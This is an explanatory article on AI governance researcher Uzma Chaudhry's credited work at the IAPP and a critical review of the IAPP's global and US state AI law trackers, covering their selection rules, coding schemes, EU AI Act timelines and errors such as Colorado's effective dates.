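# Uzma Chaudhry and the IAPP's tracking of AI laws

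## Uzma Chaudhry's career and her credited work at the IAPP

Uzma Chaudhry is a lawyer and policy researcher who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation. She was the first AI governance research fellow at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who look after data protection, and increasingly AI, inside companies and public bodies. AI governance means the laws, policies, procedures and checks that people use to direct AI systems and manage their risks. The IAPP publishes two widely used AI governance trackers, which are regularly updated tables of laws, bills and policies, sorted by fixed categories. The global tracker covers selected jurisdictions (countries, states or unions, such as the EU, that make their own laws), and the other covers the US states.

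The IAPP's public credits for its AI law trackers do not include Chaudhry, although she was its research fellow on AI while it was building them. Her name is on a long report from 2024 and on several articles. How strongly the missing credit suggests that she did not work on the trackers depends on when she was at the IAPP and how it assigns credit.

### Why a privacy association follows AI law

The IAPP is a not-for-profit organisation founded in 2000 and based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. On 10 May 2023 the IAPP (2023) announced an AI Governance Center that would offer a weekly newsletter, an annual conference, and a new course and certificate in AI governance. Many members of the Center's advisory board were chief privacy officers, including those of Microsoft, Google and eBay. That October the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan, a former director of the Responsible AI Institute, as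 the Center's first managing director.

One argument for a privacy association taking on AI is that its members were already working on AI governance. J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, argued at the launch that privacy staff can draw on their experience of judging the risks of new technology and applying many regulatory standards at once. An earlier survey by the IAPP and the consultancy FTI gave this some support. More than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using their existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

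Privacy law and AI law also overlap. Many AI systems train on or process personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can apply to them even without an AI-specific law. A privacy officer who follows data protection bills in a dozen countries now has to follow AI bills too, and a tracker saves some of that work.

The IAPP also sells training and certification. Its *Global AI Legislation Tracker* (2023) ends by calling AI law "a top tier strategic issue for organizations" and then describes the training and certification that the IAPP's Center will provide. This commercial interest is no reason to distrust the tracker's tables, which anyone can check against the laws. It matters more for the IAPP's surveys, whose results bear on how many people need its courses.

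### Two surveys of the profession

In 2023 the IAPP sent its members worldwide a 43-question survey on privacy and AI. More than 500 people from over 50 countries and territories replied over five weeks between May and July. IAPP researchers Brandon LaLonde and Saz Kanthasamy wrote a separate report on the AI answers, *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, with sponsorship from the professional services firm EY. In it, 60% of respondents said their organisation had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within 12 months.

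The 60% figure combines the 29% of respondents whose organizations had an AI governance function with the 31% who thought one likely, according to the *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023*, which draws on the same survey (IAPP, 2023). Another 35% said their organizations had none and no plans for one, and the rest were unsure. The 60% therefore depends partly on forecasts by people who may not have controlled the decision.

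The IAPP's publications differ on a second headline number, the share of organisations that had given their privacy function responsibility for AI governance. An infographic on the results gives 63%, with 16% putting the function in the lead (IAPP, 2024). The press release of 5 December 2023 (IAPP, 2023) and the *Privacy Governance Report* both give 57%, and the report also gives 55% for legal and compliance teams and 50% for security. The higher figure may leave out some respondents, such as those whose organisations did not use AI, but neither the infographic nor the press release explains the gap. The 57% seems safer to cite because the same report gives figures for other departments.

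The larger problem with either number is how respondents were recruited. The IAPP surveyed its own members, who mostly work in privacy, and members chose whether to reply. A company that had given AI to its engineers and employed no privacy staff was unlikely to be in the sample. This may partly explain the finding that privacy teams were taking on more AI work than other departments. The same caution applies to AI governance's rise from ninth to second place among strategic priorities between 2022 and 2023, because members were ranking the priorities of privacy functions. The share who picked AI governance rose from 20% to 33%.

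The IAPP conducted its next survey in spring 2024, and the results appear in its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories responded, and 25 of the questions dealt with AI governance. Seven companies, including Mastercard, IBM and the AI firm Cohere, supplied case studies. The IAPP calls this its annual governance survey, but its methodology does not explain how it found the respondents. If it surveyed its members again, the sample is skewed in the same way as the previous year's.

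Only 10 of 671 respondents, or 1.5%, reported that they would need no additional staff in the next 12 months. In their report, Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that few organisations are satisfied with their staffing. That is probably right, but the other 661 did not necessarily expect to hire. Some may have been unsure, and people rarely say in surveys that their own field has enough staff. The report's other main finding is that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, including nearly 90% of those already using AI and 30% of those not yet using it.

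By then, privacy was tied with legal and compliance as the function most often given primary responsibility for AI governance. Each was named by 22% of respondents, and IT by 17%. Sentinella and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely to feel confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where the privacy function was in charge, at 67%. The result is welcome for a privacy association, but it measures confidence rather than actual compliance.

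The surveys also give some idea of the demand for trackers. In 2023, 42% of respondents at organisations using AI named the pace of regulatory change as a challenge. In 2024, 22% said they could not keep up with evolving AI laws, guidance and requirements, while 49% said their organisation did not understand its obligations. The wording changed too much between the two years to show a trend. Still, more people seem to have struggled to understand what the rules required of them than to find out about new ones, and a table of laws helps mainly with finding out about new ones.

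Credo AI, which co-published the 2025 report, also had an interest in the subject, since it sells AI governance software. Writing for the company after an IAPP conference, Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023) described Credo AI as a "Foundational Supporter" of the association's AI governance work. Evi Fuelle later signed the 2025 report with the IAPP's Richard Sentinella.

### Chaudhry's career

Chaudhry began her career as an intellectual property lawyer in Pakistan, according to her profile at Squire Patton Boggs, the law firm where she now works. In 2021 she founded the Institute for Responsible AI & Human Rights, which the firm describes as Pakistan's first institute for AI policy research. The institute was based at the Centre for Human Rights, where she published a paper that year on automated decisions in Pakistan and the right to equality and non-discrimination.

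The profile next lists her IAPP fellowship, during which she focused on AI policy in the United States and the EU. The firm gives no start or end date for the fellowship, but the earliest evidence of it is from October 2023, when she moderated a question-and-answer session at the IAPP's AI governance training in Boston. Her first listed article for the association, "AI governance: What is being governed?", is dated 25 October without a year. It describes the European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act as proposals still under discussion, which fits 2023.

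Chaudhry's IAPP fellowship ran from October 2023 or earlier until at least June 2024, and it had probably ended by February 2025. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, which FTI Consulting (2024) announced on 4 June 2024, lists her as a research fellow. She spoke on a panel of the same name at the IAPP's Brussels conference that month. The IAPP published articles by her until 25 September 2024, but an article can come out after its author has left. By February 2025 she was representing another body, the AI Standards Hub, at the Paris AI Action Summit.

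The AI Standards Hub is a British initiative on technical standards for AI. Chaudhry supported it from a post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research on AI and data science. The Hub lists her as a research associate in AI governance, working on regulation, standards and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). At the Turing she was lead author of a 2025 publication on copyright and co-author of another on AI governance in Canada. In October 2025 she taught on a Turing training programme in Hanoi for the UK Foreign Office. She has since joined Squire Patton Boggs as an associate in its data privacy, cybersecurity and digital assets practice. She remains a member of the IAPP and holds its certificate in European data protection.

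### Who gets credit for what

Chaudhry's clearest credit at the IAPP is for the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, a guide for organisations setting up AI governance programmes. Six people sign its executive summary, three from the IAPP and three from FTI. On the report's web page, the IAPP credits only its own three, Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry (2024). Squire Patton Boggs calls her the lead author. The IAPP names no lead author in either place, so that description rests on her own side's account, though nothing contradicts it and a research fellow often does most of the drafting. The firm also lists six IAPP articles, three by Chaudhry alone and three co-written, on the objects of AI governance, the EU AI Act and online platform liability.

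The IAPP credits the August 2023 PDF, the January 2024 edition of its *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2024) and the January 2026 edition to "IAPP Research and Insights", a team under Joe Jones, rather than to individuals. Chaudhry's title placed her in the AI Governance Center, but this distinction should not carry much weight, since she and Jones worked together on the 2024 report. The IAPP does name Simpson, Denney and colleagues on the global tracker's current web page, and it credits David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan for its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024).

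| Work | Date | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Global tracker, PDF editions | August 2023, January 2024, January 2026 | "IAPP Research and Insights" |
| Global tracker, current web page | Latest comprehensive update covered in February 2026 | William Simpson, Sachal Denney, Vasilios Antonopoulos, Müge Fazlioglu |
| US state tracker, web page | May 2024, updated October 2025 | David Botero, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan |
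| *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* | December 2023 | Brandon LaLonde, Saz Kanthasamy |
| *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* | June 2024 | Joe Jones, Ashley Casovan, Uzma Chaudhry (IAPP); Nina Bryant, Luisa Resmerita, Michael Spadea (FTI) |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | 2025 | Richard Sentinella, Ashley Casovan, Joe Jones (IAPP); Evi Fuelle (Credo AI) |

No list of the people who compiled the global tracker in 2023 or 2024 seems to be public, and the current list is a poor substitute because the IAPP revises its credits after publication. For example, the web page for the 2024 report now lists Chaudhry as a "Former AI Governance Center Fellow". Leaving the association does not automatically remove a name, since the tracker page still includes a former summer intern. But the page omits Sentinella, a later research fellow who wrote the IAPP's review,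 at the end of 2024, of what had changed since the tracker's previous update, *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* (Sentinella, 2024). If he worked on the tracker itself, his name has since been removed, and the same could have happened to Chaudhry's.

Chaudhry's list of publications is weak evidence against her being a main author of either tracker. It includes co-authored articles and even a research memo but neither tracker, and a main author would probably have mentioned a resource so widely used. However, people do not usually list unsigned institutional work as a publication, so the omission is little evidence against a smaller role. The August 2023 edition of the global tracker came out before the first sign of her at the IAPP, but she could have worked on the January 2024 edition or the state tracker launched that May, since both came out during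 her fellowship. Because the IAPP names two other people for the state tracker, any uncredited work she did was most likely on the January 2024 edition of the global one.

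## How the IAPP tracks AI laws country by country

The last page of the January 2024 edition of the IAPP's global tracker lists Chaudhry (misspelt "Chaudry") as one of three contacts, along with Joe Jones and Gabrielle Schwartz, then the IAPP's AI governance research lead. The listing makes it more likely that Chaudhry had some part in that edition, though a contact is not necessarily an author. The tracker has one row for each jurisdiction, and is more reliable on which rules exist in a country than on whether they are binding and when they apply.

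### Choosing jurisdictions and filling the columns

The IAPP does not explain in any of the three PDF editions how it chose its jurisdictions. It calls them a "subset" and warns that the tracker "does not include all AI initiatives within every jurisdiction". The EU has a single row, which mentions member states mainly through their regulators. Hong Kong has a separate row from China. Switzerland, Mexico and South Africa have no row.

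A map at the front marks the jurisdictions that the IAPP covers. The IAPP notes beside it that the map does not show how active each country is on AI legislation. Bangladesh, for example, is marked but has a strategy and a policy rather than an AI statute. Countries that are not marked may still have AI laws.

The January 2026 edition sorts each country's material into four columns. In Canada's row, the first column, for AI-specific law or policy, includes the failure of the proposed AI and Data Act and a directive on the federal government's own automated decisions. The second lists relevant authorities, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the AI Safety Institute. The third covers other relevant laws, including the Bank Act and the Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The fourth, "wider AI context", combines international commitments with research institutes and government reports. The third column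 may be the most useful for many companies, because a bank's use of AI can break banking law whether or not an AI bill passes.

The IAPP puts a status label beside many of the laws. In 2023 and 2024 the labels were mostly "draft" and "in force". By 2026 the IAPP had added "enacted", for the EU's new Product Liability Directive, and "dropped", for the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive.

The IAPP also gives the label "in force" to the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and China's national AI development plan, neither of which a company can breach as it could a statute. Even for a statute, the label does not mean that every duty applies yet. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its rules began to apply two years later. Many items in the first column have no label, so readers have to work out their status from the text.

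The IAPP relies partly on readers to find mistakes. On the tracker's web page, Simpson and colleagues give an email address for reporting omissions. The IAPP has credited "valuable input" from AI governance professionals since January 2024, but it does not identify the entries that changed as a result, so readers cannot tell which ones a local lawyer has looked at.

Only IAPP members can open the live table, but the PDFs circulate freely. The law firm Skadden hosts a copy of the August 2023 edition, and Masaryk University in the Czech Republic hosts the January 2024 edition. Someone who finds the tracker through a search engine may well be reading a version that is two or three years old.

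### What changed between editions

| Edition | Jurisdictions | New rows | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 15 | | |
| January 2024 | 24 | Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Mauritius, Peru, Taiwan | Tortoise rankings removed; lines on international commitments added; "Legislation" in the title became "Law and Policy" |
| January 2026 | 29 | Hong Kong, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey, Vietnam | "Enacted" and "dropped" labels added |

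The first edition covered no African country and only Brazil in Latin America. Most rows in its table gave the country's rank in the Global AI Index, published by the news company Tortoise Media. The index compares countries on investment, innovation and implementation, so it had little to do with law. Singapore ranked third with only voluntary AI frameworks, well above Brazil, which ranked 35th and had a comprehensive AI bill before its legislature. The IAPP later removed the rankings without explaining why.

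The 2026 edition also added two years of legislative developments. Canada's bill had failed, Brazil's Senate had approved its own, and Japan had passed an AI Promotion Act. In an article on the update, Simpson calls the EU AI Act a "high-water mark" and sees a more recent trend towards lighter regulation. The same article reports new laws or rules in South Korea, Japan and China, so the trend is towards less strict laws more than fewer laws. Japan's act, for instance, asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can name those whose use of AI violates human rights.

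### Do countries begin with a strategy?

Since January 2024 the IAPP has claimed that AI governance "often, if not always" begins with a national strategy or ethics policy instead of legislation, and that this pattern appears throughout the tracker. Several rows support this. China published its development plan in 2017, and its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Chile had a national AI policy in 2021 and a draft law in 2024. Japan had a strategy in 2022 and a statute in 2025.

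Nigeria and Peru fit less well. Nigerian legislators had introduced three AI bills by late 2024, but the government did not release its strategy until September 2025. None of those bills had become law, so Nigeria is a counterexample only if failed or pending bills count. Peru is a stronger counterexample because in January 2024 it already had a law promoting the use of AI, while the IAPP still described its strategy as a first draft. "Often" therefore seems right, but "if not always" goes too far.

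The IAPP's layout also makes the pattern look stronger. In August 2023 the IAPP listed the national strategies of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea under "wider AI context" and stated that the last three countries had no AI-specific laws or policies. By January 2024 it had moved all four strategies into the first column and deleted those statements, so an entry in that column no longer meant that a country had an AI law.

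### The EU entry, edition by edition

The IAPP's summaries of the AI Act in August 2023 and January 2024 were both fair at the time. In August, the IAPP reported that the Act had reached trilogue, the negotiation between the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and would probably pass by early 2024. It listed twelve measures under debate. In January, it recorded the political agreement of the previous month and reduced the list to five general features, without any compliance dates.

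The January 2026 row is weaker. It correctly dates the first duties to 2 February 2025, when the bans on certain AI practices and a duty on staff AI literacy began to apply. But its list of current obligations omits the duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into many products. Those duties had applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that its research service updated in October 2026. The IAPP mentions only the third draft of a code of practice for these models. The row was incomplete when it was published, and a developer of such a model could have missed the duties most relevant to it.

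The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in 2026, was still a proposal in January, and the IAPP correctly described it as one. But the description was in the fourth column, where a reader looking for the law itself might not look.

The Omnibus became law that summer. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The law firm Cobalt says it entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June.

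The main change delayed the duties on high-risk AI, meaning systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts this as a ninth prohibited practice, while the guide counts two new ones.

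| Date | What applies under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
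| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, as the European Parliament notes. Without the postponement, the Annex III duties would have begun before any of the standards existed.

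The January 2026 edition does not include the new high-risk dates. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission's AI Office was due to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models the same day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Someone relying on the January edition might assume that the EU had paused the whole Act, since the IAPP wrote that the institutions were considering a pause.

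### Two errors about China

Some entries were already wrong when they were published. China regulates "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, as in deepfakes. The IAPP's August 2023 edition marked these rules "draft" and linked to an English translation of a January 2022 version. The US Library of Congress had reported in April 2023 that the rules were in effect. The IAPP probably made this mistake because it relied on the translation and did not look for a final text.

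The earlier label could have misled a company with a face-swapping app in China into thinking it still had time to prepare when the rules already applied to it. The IAPP had changed the label to "in force" by January 2024, and the 2026 edition links to the Library of Congress notice.

The second error matters less in practice because it concerns non-binding principles. In January 2024 the IAPP wrote that China was a party to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. China, which is not an OECD member, had instead endorsed the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies, which draw on the OECD's. The January 2026 edition corrects this and refers readers to the OECD's list of adherents, where they can confirm any country's position.

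The IAPP made the same correction for India and Indonesia as for China, and it deleted the OECD line for Mauritius, which is not in the G20. In January 2024 that line had appeared in 21 of the 24 rows, but not in the row for South Korea, which is an OECD member. It looks like a standard sentence that someone pasted into most rows without checking each country. The correction took up to two years to appear in a PDF edition, compared with about five months for deep synthesis.

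The 2026 edition still has smaller problems. According to New Zealand's first column, the government released an AI strategy in July 2025, but the fourth column still refers to an "eventual" national strategy. The IAPP describes Bangladesh's AI strategy and its 2024 AI policy as published, but both links lead to files with "draft" in their names.

### How to check an entry

The IAPP disclaims any warranty of accuracy and tells readers not to treat the tracker as legal advice. Anyone who needs to act on an entry can check it in a few steps:

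1. Look at the date of the edition. For a PDF, assume that anything described as a bill or proposal has since moved.
2. Open the link behind the entry and see what kind of document it is. In the 2026 edition, the item "AI guidelines and summary of regulations" for China carries the label "in force", but its links go to Bloomberg and *Time*.
3. Find the official text and any later amendments. For EU law this means EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows that the Omnibus is in force and names the laws it amends.
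4. Write down separately when the law was adopted, when it entered into force and when the particular duty applies. Check too that the document is binding.
5. Search for what the row may leave out, especially recent duties and the laws of individual EU member states. If a country has no row, start with its government's own legal database.

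## How the IAPP sorts AI bills in US states

The IAPP's US tracker is a chart that gives each bill or law its own row and marks the kinds of duty it would impose. This layout makes comparison easier than in the global tracker, which summarizes whole countries. The chart is useful for finding general AI laws and seeing roughly what they require. It is much less reliable on when a law takes effect, and it omits rules for a single industry.

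### Which bills qualify

The 3 March chart in the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* includes a bill if it applies across industries and explicitly binds private organisations. It therefore leaves out bills that concern only government, bills that create task forces or advisory councils, and bills for one sector.

On the tracker's page, the IAPP reasons that rules applying only to government generally place no immediate obligations on companies, and that sector-specific laws have limited scope. The first reason holds for most companies, but less well for those that sell AI to public agencies.

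The second reason is weaker. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to regularly audit the algorithms they use in employment decisions for bias. The IAPP names it as an example of what the chart omits, but concedes that such laws have "important implications for a broad set of businesses". Almost every company hires people, yet the IAPP omits these laws and includes laws on the most powerful AI models, which only a few companies build. The IAPP also leaves out an Illinois employment law for the same reason, so the problem remains even if a city ordinance doesn't belong in a state tracker.

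The line between a sector and a technology is also unclear. The IAPP accepts bills on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, because many industries use it, but chatbots are just as widespread. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by the tracker's two named contributors, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, mentions chatbot laws that five states passed in 2025, including Maine and New Hampshire. The March 2026 chart shows no enacted law for either state.

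The web page is little help with such cases. The IAPP says there that it will explain which AI laws it considers broadly applicable, but the text underneath is about privacy laws. In it, the IAPP discusses whether Florida's Digital Bill of Rights and Washington's My Health My Data Act are "comprehensive", and calls a law narrow if, for instance, it grants only one or two consumer data rights. The IAPP probably copied this text from its tracker of state privacy laws.

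The exclusions matter more as legislators turn to narrower bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan count more than 60 bills centred on chatbots in 30 states in 2026, and find that broad, cross-sectoral proposals have become rarer.

### The coding scheme

The chart places each bill at one of six stages. Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 AI law, went through all six in 37 days. The dates come from the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

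| Stage | Meaning | SB 205 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | On the floor of one chamber, not yet in committee | 10 April |
| In committee | Before committees of the first chamber | 10–24 April |
| In cross chamber | Through the first chamber and sent to the second | 3 May |
| In cross committee | Before committees of the second chamber | 3–4 May |
| Passed | Approved by both chambers | 8 May |
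| Signed | Signed by the governor | 17 May |

SB 205 went from the first chamber's vote to the governor's signature in two weeks, so a month-old chart could show a law as a bill in committee. The scheme also has no stage for a veto, or for a delay, court order or repeal after signing. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 in 2025 after both chambers had passed it. The March 2026 chart still links to that bill where it should link to two newer Virginia bills.

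A scope column shows which AI systems each bill covers:

- **A:** all the AI systems that the bill covers, without reference to the types below
- **F:** foundation, frontier or general-purpose models
- **D:** automated decision-making systems, or systems designed to make consequential decisions
- **G:** generative AI or synthetic content
- **Asterisk (\*):** only systems trained on personal data

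A bill can have several letters. Numbers show who would have each duty: 1 for deployers, which use AI in their own work or services; 2 for developers, which build it; and 3 for distributors, including integrators and importers. The numbers go in twelve columns, which are divided into four groups.

| Group | Type of provision | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Programme and documentation | Policies, procedures or a risk-management programme; keeping internal records |
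| | Assessments | Risk, impact or rights assessments |
| | Training | Teaching staff about AI governance |
| | Responsible individual | Naming an AI governance officer or other qualified person |
| Transparency | General notice | Publishing AI policies or general information about a system |
| | Labelling or notification | Labelling consumer-facing AI or giving notice before its use |
| | Explanation or incident reporting | Explaining AI-assisted decisions, or reporting incidents to consumers or government |
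| | Developer documentation | Giving information to organisations further down the supply chain |
| Assurance | Registration | Licensing, registration or advance disclosure to government |
| | Third-party review | External audits or assessments |
| Individual rights | Opt-out or appeal | An alternative to an AI-assisted decision, or a way to challenge it |
| | Nondiscrimination | Avoiding or reducing discriminatory effects |

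### Coding Colorado's SB 205

The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) shows how the scheme works in practice, and where it calls for judgement.

1. **Selection.** The law covers developers and deployers doing business in Colorado. It applies to decisions on education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It is therefore cross-sectoral and binds private organisations.
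2. **Scope.** Most duties concern "high-risk" systems, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. That earns a D.
3. **Governance.** Deployers must run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and keep the records for three years after they stop using it. This gives a 1 for programme and documentation and a 1 for assessments. The law requires neither staff training nor a designated AI officer.
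4. **Transparency.** Developers and deployers must publish a summary of their high-risk systems, tell consumers when they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious, and report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Each duty earns a 1 and a 2. Developers must also give deployers information about training data, testing and known limitations, which earns a 2 for developer documentation.
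5. **Assurance.** There is no mark here. The attorney general may demand documents, but companies do not have to register. They may hire an outsider to do the impact assessment, but they do not have to.
6. **Individual rights.** Deployers must offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible, for a 1. Both groups must use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for a 1 and a 2.

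This reading fills eight of the twelve columns, as the IAPP's does, but it assigns four of them to both developers and deployers, while the IAPP assigns five to both. The IAPP must have read at least one duty more broadly, possibly because developers had to document how they tested their systems and reduced the risk of bias. That duty could count under programme and documentation or under assessments.

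The letter D is also incomplete. The duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI applied to any system meant to interact with them, including an ordinary customer-service chatbot. A company that made no high-risk decisions with AI might have seen the D and wrongly concluded that the law did not apply to it.

### Why the same mark can mean different duties

The IAPP warns that a mark "does not imply identical obligations across proposals". Two bills with a 1 under assessments might differ on how often a company must carry out an assessment, what the assessment must contain and who is exempt. In Colorado, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could avoid the programme, the assessment and the public summary if they met certain conditions. The chart has no code for such exemptions.

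A mark can stand for a voluntary requirement, because the IAPP treats voluntary and mandatory requirements alike, as it explains in a review of the 2025 legislative session. Many bills offer legal protection to companies that choose to have a risk-management programme. Texas's HB 149, for example, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided that its programme substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. A Texas company without a programme would lose that defence, whereas Colorado's SB 205 would have required deployers to have such a programme.

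Some columns also combine quite different duties. For example, "explanation or incident reporting" covers both an explanation to someone refused a loan and a report to the state about a catastrophic risk. The IAPP acknowledges the difference but groups them because both come after the event.

When a bill covers several technologies, the chart also does not show which technology each duty covers. Vermont's HB 341 is marked F, D and G, so a company that uses only generative AI has to read the bill to find out which duties would apply to it.

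Apart from nondiscrimination, the IAPP's table has no column for outright bans. HB 149 prohibits AI systems that incite self-harm or crime, or generate intimate deepfakes of minors. These bans are among the law's central provisions but fit none of the twelve types.

### From two states to five

When the IAPP launched the tracker in May 2024, only Colorado and Utah had enacted laws that qualified, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *New Resource Tracks US State AI Governance Legislation*. The web page listed seven laws in four states by October 2025, and the March 2026 chart listed eight laws in five states.

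| State | Law | Scope | Main subject | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 205 | D | High-risk decisions | May 2024 |
| Utah | SB 149 | G | Disclosure of generative AI | May 2024 |
| Utah | SB 226 | G | Amendment to Utah's generative AI law | October 2025 |
| California | AB 2013 | G | Training data | October 2025 |
| California | SB 942 | G | Identifying AI-generated content | October 2025 |
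| California | SB 53 | F | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | October 2025 |
| Texas | HB 149 | A | Bans on certain harmful uses | October 2025 |
| New York | AB 6453B | F | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | March 2026 |

The eight laws create fewer than eight distinct sets of rules. SB 226 limited Utah's existing disclosure rules to riskier interactions, such as those involving financial, legal or medical advice. New York's governor signed AB 6453B on the condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's SB 53.

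The list has changed again since March. Colorado has replaced SB 205, and Connecticut had enacted an AI law by June, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*.

### How selection changes the count

Estimates of how many AI bills US states are considering range from dozens to more than 1,000, mostly because trackers count different things. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit, uses a broader definition than the IAPP. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the FPF, counted 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private companies.

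| Source of count | Period | What it covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other trackers, cited by Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | AI-related bills | Over 1,000 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | 2025 | Private-sector AI bills | 589 |
| FPF | 2025 | Bills likely to affect companies' AI development or use | 210 |
| IAPP | March 2026 | Cross-sectoral bills and laws that bind private organisations | 65 rows |

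Of the IAPP's 65 rows, eight are for laws, 55 for active bills and two for inactive bills. Nine rows each pair two bills, so there are 74 bills and laws in total. This figure comes from early in the 2026 session and includes laws from earlier years, so it is only roughly comparable with the other figures.

Much of the gap between the FPF's and the IAPP's bill counts comes from their selection rules. The IAPP excludes bills on government use, task forces, employment, health and finance, which make up about 41% of the FPF's breakdown by category. Without them, the FPF would have roughly 125 bills. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from bills on state investment, chatbots and legal liability.

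By October 2025, governors had signed eleven of that year's AI bills that directly affected the private sector, according to Gluck and colleagues. The IAPP's page, updated the same month, listed only three laws from 2025: California's SB 53, Texas's HB 149 and Utah's SB 226. A company that relied only on the IAPP's list could have missed most of the year's new AI laws for business.

### The wrong date for Colorado

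When the IAPP updated the tracker's web page on 6 October 2025, the page still gave the original effective date of Colorado's SB 205, 1 February 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) had moved the duties to 30 June 2026. The governor had signed that bill on 28 August, more than five weeks before the IAPP's update, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *SB 25B-004* (2025).

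The old date was technically defensible in October because it was still law until the amending act took effect on 25 November. But anyone planning for compliance needed the new date.

On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing SB 205, as the law firm McDermott reports in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The AI company xAI had challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice had intervened on xAI's side. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

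The IAPP has covered the change outside its tracker. In the 20 November column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) gives the January 2027 date and describes SB 205 as "never implemented". It is therefore worth searching the IAPP's news pages as well as the tracker.

The replacement for Colorado's AI Act would also need a different row in the chart, probably without the mark for assessments and perhaps without the one for nondiscrimination. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on disclosure and record-keeping, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

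The legislature's page for SB 205 would not have revealed the IAPP's mistake, because it summarises the bill as enacted in 2024 and so still gives 1 February 2026. To find the current date, a reader has to search for later bills that amend or repeal the law, or look up the current text of the Colorado statutes.

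## Chaudhry's advice on managing AI risks and legal duties

A company can learn from a tracker that a law exists, but it still has to work out how to respond. Most of Chaudhry's signed work deals with this response. She finds the part of an AI system where a risk arises and matches that risk with a control. Her method is still useful, but readers should check her summaries of the law because legislators and courts have changed some of the rules since she wrote.

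### Governing input, process and output

Chaudhry argues in "AI governance: What is being governed?" (IAPP, October 2023) that risks can come from the training data, the model or its output, so governance should cover a system's whole life cycle.

| Where the risk arises | Risk | Chaudhry's control |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Nobody can trace why the model made a prediction | Model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups |
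| Input | Training data reflects past prejudice | Data governance: accurate, representative data, lawfully collected and kept to a minimum |
| Process | Design choices or hidden patterns disadvantage some groups | Data cleaning, and audits throughout the life cycle |
| Output | Deepfakes, illegal content, copyright infringement, false answers | Laws that require labels, safeguards and summaries of copyrighted training data |

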